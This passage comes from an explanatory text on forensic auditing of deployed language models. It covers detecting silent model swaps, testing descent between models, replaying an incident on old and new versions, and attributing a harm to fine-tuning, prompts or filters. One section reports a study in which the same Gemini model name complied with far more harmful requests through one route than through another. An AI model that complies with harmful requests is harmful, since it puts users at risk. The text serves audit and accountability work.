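Some services return more than text. Along with each token, they give the log-probabilities (logarithms of the probabilities) of the most likely candidates. These are much more informative than the single token that sampling happened to pick. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the single letter "x", ask for one token in return, and repeat this at two different times. The log-probabilities vary a little from one request to the next because of hardware and traffic, so the method compares averages:

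*S* = (1/*n*) Σ |*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ|

Here *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are the average log-probabilities of token *i* in the two periods, and *n* is the number of different tokens seen. A permutation test again gives the p-value.

On 290 altered copies of five open models, the method scored 0.915 and Model Equality Testing scored 0.670, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Hourly checks for a year would cost about 14 cents at GPT-4.1 prices, against $146 for Model Equality Testing. The method could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning, but every method had difficulty detecting LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. After 256 steps, LoRA had moved the weights of one small model about 250 times less than ordinary fine-tuning. The vendor might well have used LoRA to make B, although a commercial fine-tune would usually change a model more than these deliberately small ones did.

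Chauvin and colleagues also monitored 189 commercial endpoints every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models, where customers might expect the least change. They found none in OpenAI's 19 endpoints. Nobody confirmed any of the changes. Of the four providers they had asked about earlier suspected changes, two didn't reply and two declined to give details. The method can't distinguish new weights from new serving software. Only 23% of the endpoints available to them through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many providers, returned log-probabilities.

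The 2026 method of Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues needs only the text. It relies on prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the model's first choice. If one token leads the other by *d* in the model's raw scores and the temperature is *T*, the model picks the leader with probability

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*d*/*T*))

When two tokens are exactly tied, each comes up half the time. If an update gives one of them a logit lead of 0.01, its share at temperature 1 rises from 50% to 50.2%, which would take an enormous number of requests to detect. At temperature 0.001, its share rises to more than 99.99%, which a few dozen requests would reveal. If one token was already well ahead before the update, a low temperature makes the update harder to detect, because the model gives the same answer before and after.

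The method finds near-ties by sending random prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keeping those that get more than one answer. This took fewer than 1,500 requests on most of the commercial services tested. Monitoring those prompts costs about a thirtieth as much as earlier text-only methods. The method requires lowering the temperature, so it won't work as designed on GPT-6 Astra, which doesn't accept a custom temperature.

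### Tool calls and hidden system prompts

Companies that resell a model often add their own system prompt. This changes the wording of replies, so a text comparison can wrongly suggest that the weights have changed too. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proposes comparing tool calls instead. Many models can call software tools, for example to add an event to a calendar. When several tools would do the job equally well, each model has its own pattern of choices.

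AgentProv gives the model several interchangeable tools in each of 20 situations and repeats each situation 50 times, for 1,000 requests in total. The model's fingerprint is the share of times it chose each tool, called none or produced a malformed call. To compare two fingerprints, AgentProv computes the squared distance between them and runs a permutation test within each situation. In a comparison of 36 models, AgentProv distinguished all 630 pairs. Model Equality Testing did too, so this result alone is no reason to prefer AgentProv.

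The difference appeared in an experiment that added a system prompt to five small models without changing their weights, so every detection was a false alarm about the weights. The experiment compared four methods, including an adapted form of LLMmap and the Rank-based Uniformity Test, which checks how highly the reference model would have ranked the tokens that the endpoint chose (*DiFR*, 2025).

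| False alarms | Blank prompt | One sentence | Long prompt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 10 of 15 (67%) |
| Rank-based Uniformity Test | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 8 of 15 (53%) |
| LLMmap (adapted) | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 3 of 15 (20%) |
| AgentProv | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 15 (7%) |

The blank prompt was only a single space, but it still set off Model Equality Testing on three of the five models. Each percentage comes from only 15 tests, all on models with fewer than two billion parameters, so the gap between 7% and 67% is more convincing than either number.

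Whether these count as errors depends on the investigator's question. If she wants to know whether B's weights were running, she needs a test that ignores the system prompt. If she wants to know whether customers were using the same served system in May and June, a new system prompt is a real change, and Model Equality Testing correctly detects it. Running both tests could help identify the cause, since a difference in the text but not in the tool choices is more likely to come from a changed prompt or serving setup than from a changed model.

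AgentProv also requires the investigator to give the model a list of tools, which she can do through an API but not through a chat window on a pharmacy's website. A provider can avoid detection by answering some requests with the genuine model and the rest with a substitute. In two experiments with OpenAI models, AgentProv missed a cheaper substitute once the genuine model was answering 40% to 50% of requests. Of nine endpoints run by outside companies, AgentProv accepted seven as genuine and Model Equality Testing accepted one, but nobody outside those companies knows which verdicts were correct.

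### One Gemini name, two routes

In a study published on an online forum in June 2026, a researcher tested whether the same model name always gives the same behaviour. The researcher sent the same 100 harmful requests to `gemini-3.1-pro-preview` through Google's own API and through OpenRouter at the same time. Eleven language models from different companies graded the replies. By their median verdict, 57% of the replies through OpenRouter were harmful, compared with 12% through Google's API.

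OpenRouter also lets customers choose between two routes that it labels as different Google services. Both returned the same dated identifier, but one route complied with 27% of the requests and the other with 2%, by a stricter automatic count of replies that explicitly agreed to help. As a control, the researcher sent two batches through a single route, and both had a compliance rate of about 19%, so the comparison itself did not cause the gap.

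Behaviour under the dated identifier also changed over time. On five occasions within twelve days, the automatic count through OpenRouter was 57%, 57%, 35%, 39% and 19%. No mixture of routes with rates of 27% and 2% gives 57%, so at least one of them must have behaved differently on the earlier dates, or a third route was involved. OpenRouter might also have sent a growing share of requests to the stricter route, which could explain part of the decline.

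This study had one author and tested one model name on 100 prompts. Most measurements used a single reply per prompt, and 36 of the 100 outcomes flipped between the first two runs even though the total stayed the same. The route labels are OpenRouter's own, and the researcher could not check which Google service, if either, handled each route. The gaps are too large for sampling noise to explain, but the study does not establish whether the weights, a hidden prompt or something else caused them. It still shows why an investigator should record the route as well as the model name when collecting reference samples.

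### Testing whether one model descends from another

The pharmacy's investigator may also need to show that B was derived from A, for instance if the vendor claims to have trained B from scratch. This is a different question from whether the two systems are the same, because B can be derived from A and still behave quite differently.

If the investigator can get both sets of weights, she can compare them directly. Training starts from random weights, so two models trained separately end up with unrelated weights even if they share a design and training data. Fine-tuning starts from existing weights and usually changes them only a little. A LoRA fine-tune that is almost undetectable from a model's replies is therefore easy to recognise from its weights.

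An investigator testing whether one model descends from another can set the false-alarm rate in advance. A neural network's internal units have no natural order, so if two models are unrelated, the order in which one stores its units matches the other no better than a random shuffle would. The chance that unrelated models match more closely in their stored order than in all of 999 random shuffles is one in 1,000. The rate of missed descendants has no such guarantee, because it depends on how much further training took place. Someone who wanted to hide the link could reorder the units without changing the model's replies, so a careful test has to match up the two models' units first.

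Similar weights show that two models are related, but not which came first. A and B would look just as similar if the developer had copied the vendor's model, or if both companies had started from a third model. Dated files or hashes would be needed to tell which happened. Weight comparison also misses a model trained from scratch on A's replies, which could repeat A's false claim about the cold remedy without containing any of A's weights.

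Without the weights, the investigator can compare only outputs, which are much weaker evidence. Models from one family tend to behave alike. In Wang, Zhao and colleagues' tests, models from different families were typically two to three times as far apart in their tool choices as models within a family. The Hermes models were made by applying one fine-tuning recipe to three base models, and each stayed closer to its own base than to the other Hermes models. If B followed the same pattern, its tool choices would point to A.

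But in the same data, the distances between models' outputs can mislead in both directions. A reasoning version of Qwen3 was about 14 times as far from the other Qwen3 models as they were from one another, so an output test would probably have called it unrelated. The R1-Distill models descend from different base models but clustered together because they had learned from the same source. Gao and colleagues also found large distances between the text of some generations of OpenAI's GPT models. Neither team turned these distances into a test of descent with a measured error rate, so a court should treat similar outputs as a reason to ask for the weights.

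### When the version no longer runs

All the endpoint tests identify the system that is running when the investigator sends her prompts. On 8 July, that is B with the filter. Even if she finds that the chatbot differs from A, the vendor could have switched models on any date before 8 July, including after the customer's injury. To identify the system that was running on 10 June, she needs evidence saved from that time.

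The best evidence is a set of reliably dated replies to fixed prompts. Facchini could show that behaviour under one OpenAI model name had changed over a year only because he still had the responses from 2025. The pharmacy chain's stored conversations may be nearly as good. If the investigator can get A and B, she can put the customers' questions from early June to both and test which set of new replies is closer to the stored ones. She would need to use the system prompt from that time and leave out later conversations, which the filter affected.

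With both sets of weights, she can use even the single harmful reply, by calculating the probability that each model would have written exactly those words in answer to that question. Suppose the reply is 60 tokens long and B gives each token, on average, a probability 10% higher than A does. B was then 1.1⁶⁰, or about 300, times as likely as A to produce the reply. If the two models differ little on such questions, the ratio will be close to 1 and the reply will not help. The calculation also compares only the models she has, so the ratio may still be high if a third version wrote the reply. She would also have to establish that the file the vendor gives her is the B of early June and not a later revision. A hash from the time would be much better evidence of this than the vendor's word.

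If nobody kept any replies, weights or hashes from June, no test of the chatbot in July can show which version answered. The chain could have protected itself cheaply by testing the chatbot regularly, as Gao and colleagues paid less than a dollar for each audit with one set of prompts. If the chain had asked its chatbot the same few dozen questions every week from March and stored the replies, it would probably have noticed the switch of 2 June within days, whether or not the vendor announced it.

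## Testing an incident again on old and new versions

Suppose the records show that version B answered the customer on 10 June, and suppose the vendor and the developer agree to let the investigator run their models. She can then put the customer's question to A and B repeatedly and count how often each gives the dangerous advice. Running the recorded inputs of an incident again, on the same version or another one, is called replay.

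### How a replay works

1. Restore the system of 10 June. The investigator loads B with the system prompt, sampling settings, retrieved documents, tool results and stored memories of that day, and leaves out the filter of 17 June. She gives A the same setup, so that only the weights differ. If other components had changed too, she would need more combinations than these two.
2. Check that B can still produce the harmful reply. If it never does so in 500 runs, its true rate is probably below 0.6%. Either the customer was very unlucky or the setup is missing something.
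3. Run each version many times, alternating between them, so that a server fault halfway through affects both.
4. Grade the replies without knowing which version wrote them. The investigator fixes the rule beforehand, for example that a reply is harmful if it approves taking both products at full dose. She then removes the version names, shuffles the replies and gives them to pharmacists or to a grading model.
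5. Compare the two harmful-reply rates.

Graders should apply the standards that were in force when the incident happened. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer-service model for food delivery that its operator retrains on the model's failures. The paper judges each failure against the policy that applied when it happened, because the company revises its policies independently of the model. If the pharmacy chain had banned all advice about doses on 20 June, a grader who applied the new ban would count many correct answers from early June as failures.

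It also helps to grade the harm itself rather than general quality. The first model Jiang and colleagues trained completed many more simulated customer requests than the untuned original, but also produced more confirmed failures.

### Recorded messages or a simulated customer

The pharmacy customer got the harmful reply after asking a single question, so the investigator only has to resend that question. Many conversations are longer. Suppose the customer had first asked how many painkillers she could take, received an answer from B, and only then asked about the cold remedy.

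A tester can keep the recorded conversation, including B's first answer, and ask each version only for the next reply. Both versions then start from the same point, but A has to continue a conversation that B began. If B's first answer was casual about doses, A may pick up the same tone and give the harmful advice more often than it would have if it had written the first answer itself. The test then understates the difference between the versions.

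The investigator could instead let each version write all its own replies and keep only the customer's messages, but those messages may no longer fit the conversation. If A answers the first question by referring her to a pharmacist, her recorded second message might still be "Thanks, and the cold remedy too?", which only makes sense if A had said yes. That could make A more likely to agree or more cautious, so even the direction of the bias is hard to predict.

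Jiang and colleagues cut each failed conversation at the model's first wrong decision and retrain the model from that point. The same point is a good place to start a replay with recorded messages, because B had made no known error before it. The replay then tests whether A would have made the same mistake in the same position, but not whether A would have reached that position.

The replay can cover the whole conversation if another language model plays the customer, using the aims and facts in the transcript and responding to whatever each version writes. The result then depends on how the simulated customer behaves. If it keeps pressing for a yes, it will raise the harmful-reply rate of whichever version gives in more easily, perhaps far above the rate real customers experience. If it accepts the first referral to a pharmacist, the test will miss that version's tendency to give in.

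The investigator should use the same simulator and instructions for both versions, repeat the test with a second simulator, and compare a sample of the simulated conversations with real ones from the chain's records. I would trust a difference between A and B much more if it appeared with both recorded messages and simulated customers, because the two methods have different biases.

### Comparing the rates

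Suppose A gives the harmful reply in 10 of 500 runs and B in 50 of 500. The rates are 2% and 10%, a difference of 8 percentage points. The usual 95% interval for a difference between two rates is

0.08 ± 1.96 × √(0.02 × 0.98/500 + 0.10 × 0.90/500)

or about 5 to 11 points. Chance is therefore a poor explanation, and the June fine-tuning probably made this reply more likely.

With 50 runs of each version and the same rates, the counts of harmful replies would be 1 and 5. Fisher's exact test takes the total of six as given and calculates how often a random division between the two versions would be at least this uneven. That would happen about 20% of the time, so the investigator could not rule out chance.

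The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran into this problem with two checkpoints (copies of a model's weights from different points in its training) of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. AISI tested both on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. The earlier checkpoint completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, and the newer one in 6 of 10, according to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*.

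The success rate doubled, but Fisher's exact test gives p = 0.37. Two identical models would produce a gap this large more than a third of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise from 30% to 60%, AISI would need about 42 attempts with each checkpoint, and each attempt can use up to 100 million tokens. AISI has other evidence that the newer checkpoint is stronger. For example, it completed a second simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and the earlier checkpoint had never completed that attack. Repeating a question to a pharmacy chatbot takes very little compute, so the investigator has no such reason to stop at ten runs.

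The shared name also caused confusion. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* explains that some people thought Mythos Preview was no better at hacking than GPT-5.5 because some benchmark results came from the early checkpoint. They were right about that checkpoint, but Anthropic had given its partners a stronger version with the same name.

The 8-point difference applies to one question in one wording. To find out whether B is generally worse at questions about combining medicines, the investigator could write 50 such questions and run each ten times. Ten runs of one question would give her less information than one run each of ten questions, and she would have to account for that. When AISI estimates how long a task models can complete, it accounts for this by repeatedly resampling both the tasks and the runs and checking how much the estimate changes.

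### Would version A have given her the same reply?

For the customer's own case, the investigator needs the probability of necessity (PN). Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, give a formal definition, which for the pharmacy case reads

PN = P(harmless if A had answered | B answered and the reply was harmful)

If *a* and *b* are the harmful-reply rates of A and B, and *b* is the larger, Tian and Pearl's bounds are

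(*b* − *a*)/*b* ≤ PN ≤ min(*b*, 1 − *a*)/*b*

With *a* = 0.02 and *b* = 0.10, PN is between 0.8 and 1.

In 1,000 occasions exactly like that of 10 June, B would give the harmful reply on 100 and A on 20. PN has a range because it depends on how many of A's 20 are among B's 100, which is unknown.

| Overlap between A's 20 and B's 100 | B's harmful occasions on which A would have been safe | PN |
|---|---|---|
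| All 20 | 80 of 100 | 0.80 |
| 2, as expected if the two replies are independent | 98 of 100 | 0.98 |
| None | 100 of 100 | 1.00 |

More runs would improve the estimates of the 100 and the 20, but not of the overlap, because only one version answers each time. Tian and Pearl show that PN is exactly 0.8 if the change from A to B never prevented a harmful reply that A would have given. Epidemiologists often make the corresponding assumption about toxic exposures. That assumption is harder to defend for fine-tuning, which can make a model safer on one run and more dangerous on another.

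The lower bound also has a margin of error. B's rate is five times A's in the test, but with these counts the true ratio could plausibly be from 2.6 to 9.8, so the lower bound could be from 0.61 to 0.90. According to Tian and Pearl, courts have often required a ratio above 2, which guarantees a PN above one half if nothing else distorts the comparison. In a replay, the investigator chooses which version answers, so the usual distortions don't arise if she has restored the system correctly.

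Extra information can narrow the range. *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"* (Kuroki, 2012) derives tighter bounds from measured characteristics of the cases, and *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) derives them from partial knowledge of the causal structure. In a replay, a useful characteristic, such as which product page a search tool returned, would vary between runs but not depend on the version.

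Work on counterfactual text generation tries to answer the question for one particular reply. Ordinary replay draws new random numbers each time. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, keep the original randomness and change only the model. They treat each token as the winner of a contest:

next token = the *v* with the largest ℓ(*v*) + *U*(*v*)

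Here ℓ(*v*) is the model's score for token *v*, and *U*(*v*) is random noise from a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution. This picks tokens with exactly the same probabilities as ordinary sampling. To apply the method to the pharmacy case, the investigator would:

1. draw noise values at random from those that would have made B write exactly the reply of 10 June;
2. run A with the same noise;
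3. repeat this many times and count how often A's reply is harmless.

*Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) points out that this method favours the original text. If the original token's odds relative to the alternatives are higher under the second model, that model picks it again. Suppose the whole reply depends on one choice between "Yes" and "Ask", and "Yes", the harmful choice, has a probability of 10% in B and 2% in A. Any noise that makes A choose "Yes" also makes B choose it, so A would repeat the harm in a fifth of the cases where B causes it, and PN is 0.8. With fresh noise for A, PN is 0.98, and both calculations fit the replay data perfectly.

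Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that data on rates cannot identify the right mechanism, and defend theirs mainly on the grounds that it is simple and has long been used in research on decision-making. If the assumption holds, the method adds a set of specific replies that A might have written on that occasion. It needs the scores of both models, so it won't work through a chat window. In experiments on two open models, Ravfogel and colleagues found that changes aimed at one trait, such as how a model handles gender, also altered unrelated text.

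The gap between 0.8 and 0.98 can change the finding about causation. Suppose there is a 60% chance that a safe reply would have stopped the customer from taking both products. The probability that A would have spared her the injury is then 0.48 at the lower bound and 0.59 if the replies are independent. Only the second figure is above 0.5, so whether B's fine-tuning "more likely than not" caused her injury depends on an assumption about random numbers. An investigator should therefore report the whole range and state the assumption behind any single figure.

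### When the test changes too

Testing versions A and B on the same day with the same grader avoids many measurement problems. These problems recur if the investigator compares her results with an older test or tests a version C that the vendor released after the complaint.

The grader may have changed between replays. Suppose pharmacists graded the first replay correctly, and a grading model later replaced them. If the model misses a fifth of harmful replies and wrongly flags 3% of harmless ones, the measured rates will be 4.5% for A and 10.7% for B. The ratio between them falls from 5 to 2.4, and the lower bound on PN from 0.8 to 0.58, although neither version has changed. Blind grading doesn't prevent this, because the grader makes the same mistakes with both versions.

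The scoring method can change as well. METR, a research non-profit, estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task that it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. If *t* is the length of a task and *h* the time horizon, METR models the chance of success as

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*β*(log *h* − log *t*)))

where *β* controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that until 3 March 2026 the calculation wrongly included a penalty on steep curves. The penalty flattened every curve, and for the strongest models, which fail few of the tasks, a flatter curve meant a longer time horizon. Removing it cut recent models' time horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on older ones. The models were the same before and after. Someone who compared a February figure with an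 April one could have concluded that a model had deteriorated. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists the correction with its date, so a careful reader can avoid that mistake.

The choice of test cases can also change the result. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes expanding the set from 170 tasks to 228, and reports that the trend depends somewhat on which tasks are included. For a single model, the difference can be large. Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours on all the tasks and just over 7 hours on those that METR had never published.

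Tools cause a similar problem. If the pharmacy chain corrected a product page after the complaint, a chatbot that looks up the page today may give safe advice with either set of weights. Stored tool results solve this only for the lookups that B made on 10 June. If A searches for something else, the investigator has to rebuild the tool as it was that day.

The training data for a version made after the incident may also include the incident itself. The vendor might add the customer's question on purpose, or the developer might collect it from news coverage. Version C could then refuse that exact question and still approve a different pair of products that both contain paracetamol.

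The investigator can protect herself against most of these changes:

- She pins the grader, meaning that she uses one fixed model version with fixed instructions. If she has to replace it, she grades the old replies again with the new one.
- She runs an anchor version in every round. This is a model whose weights she holds herself, so that they cannot change. If the anchor's harmful-reply rate rises from 4% to 8% between two rounds, something in the test has changed, and a similar rise for the chatbot is no evidence of a worse version.
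- She keeps some cases private. These are variants of the customer's question with other products and other wording. If C has improved much more on the published question than on the variants, the vendor probably fixed only the question that made the news.

Private cases must resemble the public one in kind and difficulty. Opus 4.6 scored lower on METR's private tasks than on its public ones, and METR suspects that this mostly reflects how much a few tasks can move a score. Nearly all of the difference came from a handful of public tasks about optimising code and models, which Opus 4.6 is good at generally. Training on the public tasks could also produce such a drop, but Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained Opus 4.6 on them, and METR's own simple checks found no sign of memorised answers.

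### OpenAI's comparison of two GPT-5 versions

In October 2025 OpenAI published a comparison of two named versions of ChatGPT's default model, from 15 August and 3 October. Other language models graded each reply on whether it broke OpenAI's policies. Four of the thirteen categories show the range of results.

| Share of replies without a violation | August version | October version |
|---|---|---|
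| Mental health (delusions, psychosis, mania) | 27.3% | 92.6% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 50.7% | 97.6% |
| Self-harm intent | 87.4% | 93.3% |
| Extremism | 93.3% | 92.5% |

The first two tests were new, and OpenAI ran them retrospectively on the August version. This is good practice because both versions faced the same cases and the same kind of grader. However, OpenAI built these tests around cases its existing models handled badly. A test made from old failures tends to exaggerate the next version's improvement, because that version may have new weaknesses the test doesn't cover.

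OpenAI estimates a smaller improvement in real conversations than on the mental health test. Violations on the test fell by about 90%. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that substandard replies in difficult mental health conversations fell by 65% in recent use. The two figures use different criteria, so the choice of cases may not explain the whole gap.

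Clinicians also compared replies and judged that the new model gave 39% to 52% fewer undesirable ones than GPT-4o. Because GPT-4o is an older model, this doesn't show what changed between August and October. The clinicians agreed with one another in 71% to 77% of cases, which suggests that a different group might have found quite different rates. OpenAI warns that its later measurements may not be comparable with these.

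For someone harmed by ChatGPT in September 2025, the comparison is useful evidence that a safer version was possible a few weeks later, but it is no substitute for replaying that person's own conversation. The new version did slightly worse on a test of factual questions, where the rate of false answers rose from 49% to 52%.

### Did GPT-4 get worse in 2023?

People can easily misread a difference between versions, as an early and much-discussed comparison shows. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) ran the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on the same tasks, at a temperature of 0.1. GPT-4's accuracy at deciding whether a number is prime fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, but the June version of GPT-4 mostly skipped it, and GPT-4's average answer shrank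 from 638 characters in March to 4 in June.

Many readers concluded from the study that OpenAI had made GPT-4 less capable. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a critique from the same year, objects that the study measured behaviour (what a model does with a given prompt) rather than capability (what it can do with a suitable prompt). Every number in the first version of the study was prime. In the critique's own test of 500 composite numbers, the pattern reversed and the June version did better. The March version had mostly been guessing "prime" and the June version "composite", so neither could really do the task.

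The figures of 84.0% and 51.1% come from Chen and colleagues' revised study, which used 500 primes and 500 composites. They seem to contradict the critique, probably because the two sets of composites were very different. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random, and about 95% of the composites in their range are divisible by a prime below 30. The critique left out all such numbers. The March version probably recognised easy composites, such as even numbers, and guessed at the hard ones.

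The study's programming test had a related flaw. It counted a response as a failure if it wouldn't run exactly as written. The June version often added text around its code, so those responses failed even if the code was correct.

The distinction between behaviour and capability matters less for a customer who has already received harmful advice, because the model's behaviour hurt her whether or not a better prompt would have produced a safe answer. It matters more if the investigator wants to claim that fine-tuning removed B's knowledge of paracetamol, because a change in answers to one prompt can't establish that. Zou himself told Scientific American, in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, that it is very difficult to say in general whether either model was getting better or worse.

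### When the old version has gone

Replaying an incident requires a working copy of the old version. OpenAI could test its August 2025 model again in October because it still had the weights. Outsiders can't do this unless the company still offers the version. In 2023, according to *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, OpenAI kept snapshots available for only a few months. It now gives several months' notice before retiring most versions, but an injured person may not sue until years later.

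Even if Anthropic keeps its commitment to preserve its models' weights, an investigator would still need the company's permission and help to run a retired model. Anthropic could run the investigator's prompts itself and return every reply. An independent observer could check that the hash of the weights matched the records, so that the company wouldn't be testing its own product unsupervised.

An old version is easier to access if someone other than the original provider still has it, as Amazon did with Claude 3 Haiku. Anyone with a copy of an open-weight model can run it indefinitely, but they may lack the system prompt, filters and serving software that the original provider used.

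Fine-tuned versions can disappear in ways their owners don't expect. If the pharmacy's vendor made B with LoRA, it may have stored only the added weights, which are useless without A. If the developer then deletes A, nobody can run either version. If the vendor trained B through the developer's API, it may never have had a copy of the weights.

If A is gone, the investigator can still measure B's harmful-reply rate and test B with and without the filter, but she has to rely on saved replies for A. Chen and colleagues published all their prompts and the models' replies, so anyone can regrade those replies by a different rule. The critique's test of composite numbers, however, required putting new questions to the models, which was possible only because OpenAI still offered both snapshots.

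## Separating the effects of weights, prompts and safeguards

The replays of A and B changed only the weights. But vendors often change several parts of a served system within a few weeks, as the pharmacy's vendor did when it fine-tuned the model on 2 June and added a filter on 17 June. To separate the effects of such changes, the investigator has to test combinations of parts, including some that no customer ever used.

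### Changing one part at a time

In a component swap, the investigator changes one part of the served system, holds the rest fixed, and measures the harmful-reply rate with each setting. She has to choose both settings, because deleting the system prompt, for example, is a different test from restoring the May prompt. If the vendor never ran B without a prompt, deleting it may produce behaviour that no customer has seen, so the May prompt is usually the better comparison.

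Swapping one part measures its effect only under the current settings of the other parts. A new prompt might not affect A but greatly affect B. Testing every combination of *k* parts with two settings each takes 2^*k* tests. Two parts need 4 tests and five parts need 32, or 16,000 runs at 500 runs per test. That is practical for one question to a chatbot, but not for AISI's simulated network attacks, which cost far more to run.

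She can often manage with fewer:

- A question about one part on one date needs only two tests, one of the system as it was and one with that part changed.
- A filter that only reads a finished reply and blocks it needs no new runs of the model. The investigator can pass saved replies through the filter and count the harmful ones that get past. A filter that makes the model try again does need new runs.
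- If the parts act independently, *k* + 1 tests are enough: one of the original system and one for each change on its own. Five changes then need 6 tests.
- If parts interact only in pairs, 16 well-chosen combinations of five parts reveal every single effect and every pairwise one. Statisticians call this a fractional factorial design.

Checking whether the effects are independent takes only one more test. The investigator makes all the changes together and sees whether the result matches the sum of the separate effects.

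### The fine-tuning and the filter

Suppose the investigator runs the 1,000 replies from her replay through the filter of 17 June. The filter lets through 5 of A's 10 harmful replies and 15 of B's 50.

| Harmful-reply rate | No filter | With filter | Effect of the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 1% | −1 point |
| B | 10% | 3% | −7 points |
| Effect of the fine-tuning | +8 points | +2 points | |

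The two changes interact. If their effects simply added, B with the filter would have had a rate of 2 + 8 − 1 = 9%, not 3%. The filter blocks 70% of B's harmful replies but half of A's. This could happen if the filter looks for stated doses and B states them more often.

The right comparison depends on the date of the harm. The chatbot had no filter on 10 June, so the fine-tuning added 8 percentage points to this customer's risk, and the probability of necessity should also use the unfiltered rates. The vendor could correctly reply that its fine-tuning adds only 2 points for someone who asked in July, but that figure doesn't apply to this customer. The 2-point increase would also be hard to detect. Even with 500 replies from each version, its 95% interval runs from about 0.3 to 3.7 points.

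The investigator can also ask whether the filter would have stopped the reply of 10 June. She doesn't need rates for this, because she can run the reply itself through the filter. However, the vendor wrote the filter after the complaint and may have tested it on this reply. If so, a block would show little about whether a filter built in May would have stopped the reply.

### Dividing the total between the changes

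A regulator might ask a different question. Between May and July the harmful-reply rate rose from 2% to 3%, so how much of that point comes from each change? Lloyd Shapley's formula of 1953, which he devised to divide the gains of a coalition among its members, gives each change its average effect over all the orders in which someone could have made the changes:

φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (*k* − |S| − 1)! / *k*!] × [*r*(S ∪ {*i*}) − *r*(S)]

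Here *i* is one of the *k* changes, S stands for each possible group of the other changes (including the empty group), and *r*(S) is the harmful-reply rate when only the changes in S have been made. The factorials give the share of orders in which exactly the changes in S come before *i*. With two changes there are two orders, so each counts for half.

| Order | Fine-tuning | Filter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
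| Fine-tuning first | +8 | −7 | +1 |
| Filter first | +2 | −1 | +1 |
| Average (Shapley) | +5 | −4 | +1 |

The shares always add up to the total, which makes them attractive for reports. But they are calculated partly from an order in which the changes were not made, and from A with the filter, a system that no customer ever used. They also depend on how the investigator counts the parts. Suppose she counts the filter as two parts, a detector and a rule that blocks what the detector flags, neither of which does anything alone. The fine-tuning's share then rises from 5 points to 6, although the system is unchanged.

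The Shapley shares account for the chatbot's present rate of 3%. They do not apply to the customer's injury, because a filter added a week later cannot have reduced the fine-tuning's effect on 10 June from 8 points to 5.

### Where "but for" reasoning fails

The usual test of a suspected cause is whether the harm would have happened but for that cause. The test can mislead when causes overlap. Suppose that on 2 June the vendor also rewrote the system prompt to demand direct answers, and consider two possible sets of results:

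| Harmful-reply rate | Neither change | Fine-tuning only | New prompt only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either change is enough | 2% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Both changes are needed | 2% | 2% | 2% | 10% |

If either change alone is enough to raise the rate from 2% to 10%, undoing only one of them leaves the rate at 10%. Under the but-for test, neither change then counts as a cause, although together they raised the rate by 8 points. If both are needed, undoing either one brings the rate back to 2%, so each change counts as the cause of all 8 points.

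Shapley's formula gives each change 4 points in both situations, but the remedies differ. To make the chatbot safe again, the vendor has to undo both changes if either alone is enough to cause the harm, but only one if the harm requires both. An investigator should therefore publish all four rates (with neither change, each change alone, and both together) along with any shares she calculates.

Neumann and Singh give an example in which several components cause harm only in combination. An employee tells a company's mental health chatbot that he feels overwhelmed. A database adds his recent messages about deadlines and late nights, an outside service classifies the case as a crisis, and a language model writes a crisis response. The employee ends up with a formal report on file. Each component could pass its own test, because the database retrieved real messages and the model responded sensibly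 to the classification it received.

A safeguard can also mask a fault in the model. Suppose A had produced the harmful reply in 10% of runs since March, but an older filter kept the rate users saw at 1%. In June the vendor removes that filter to make the chatbot faster, and complaints begin. The removal is the only recent change, so comparing May with June identifies only the removal as a cause. A model without the fault would also have prevented the harm, but the comparison misses the fault because it was present in both months.

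Engineers often look for the change that introduced a fault by testing the midpoint of the system's history, then the midpoint of the half where the fault first appears, and so on. Searching sixteen changes this way takes four tests. The method works well if one change is responsible. If either of two changes is enough to cause the fault, the search finds the earlier one, and if both are needed, it finds the later one. If a safeguard hid the fault until it was removed, the search finds the removal rather than the change that introduced the fault.

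The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a definition of actual causation to deal with such cases. In simplified form, an event is an actual cause of a harm if:

1. both happened;
2. without the event, and with certain other facts held fixed, the harm would not have happened;
3. the event includes nothing superfluous.

Further conditions limit which facts the investigator may hold fixed. Under Halpern and Pearl's 2005 definition, she may suppose that the vendor had kept the old prompt. If either change alone was enough to produce the harm, the harm then depends on the fine-tuning, so the fine-tuning counts as a cause. The prompt change counts as a cause by the same reasoning. Under Halpern's 2015 revision, she may hold facts fixed only as they actually were, so the two changes together are the cause and each is part of it.

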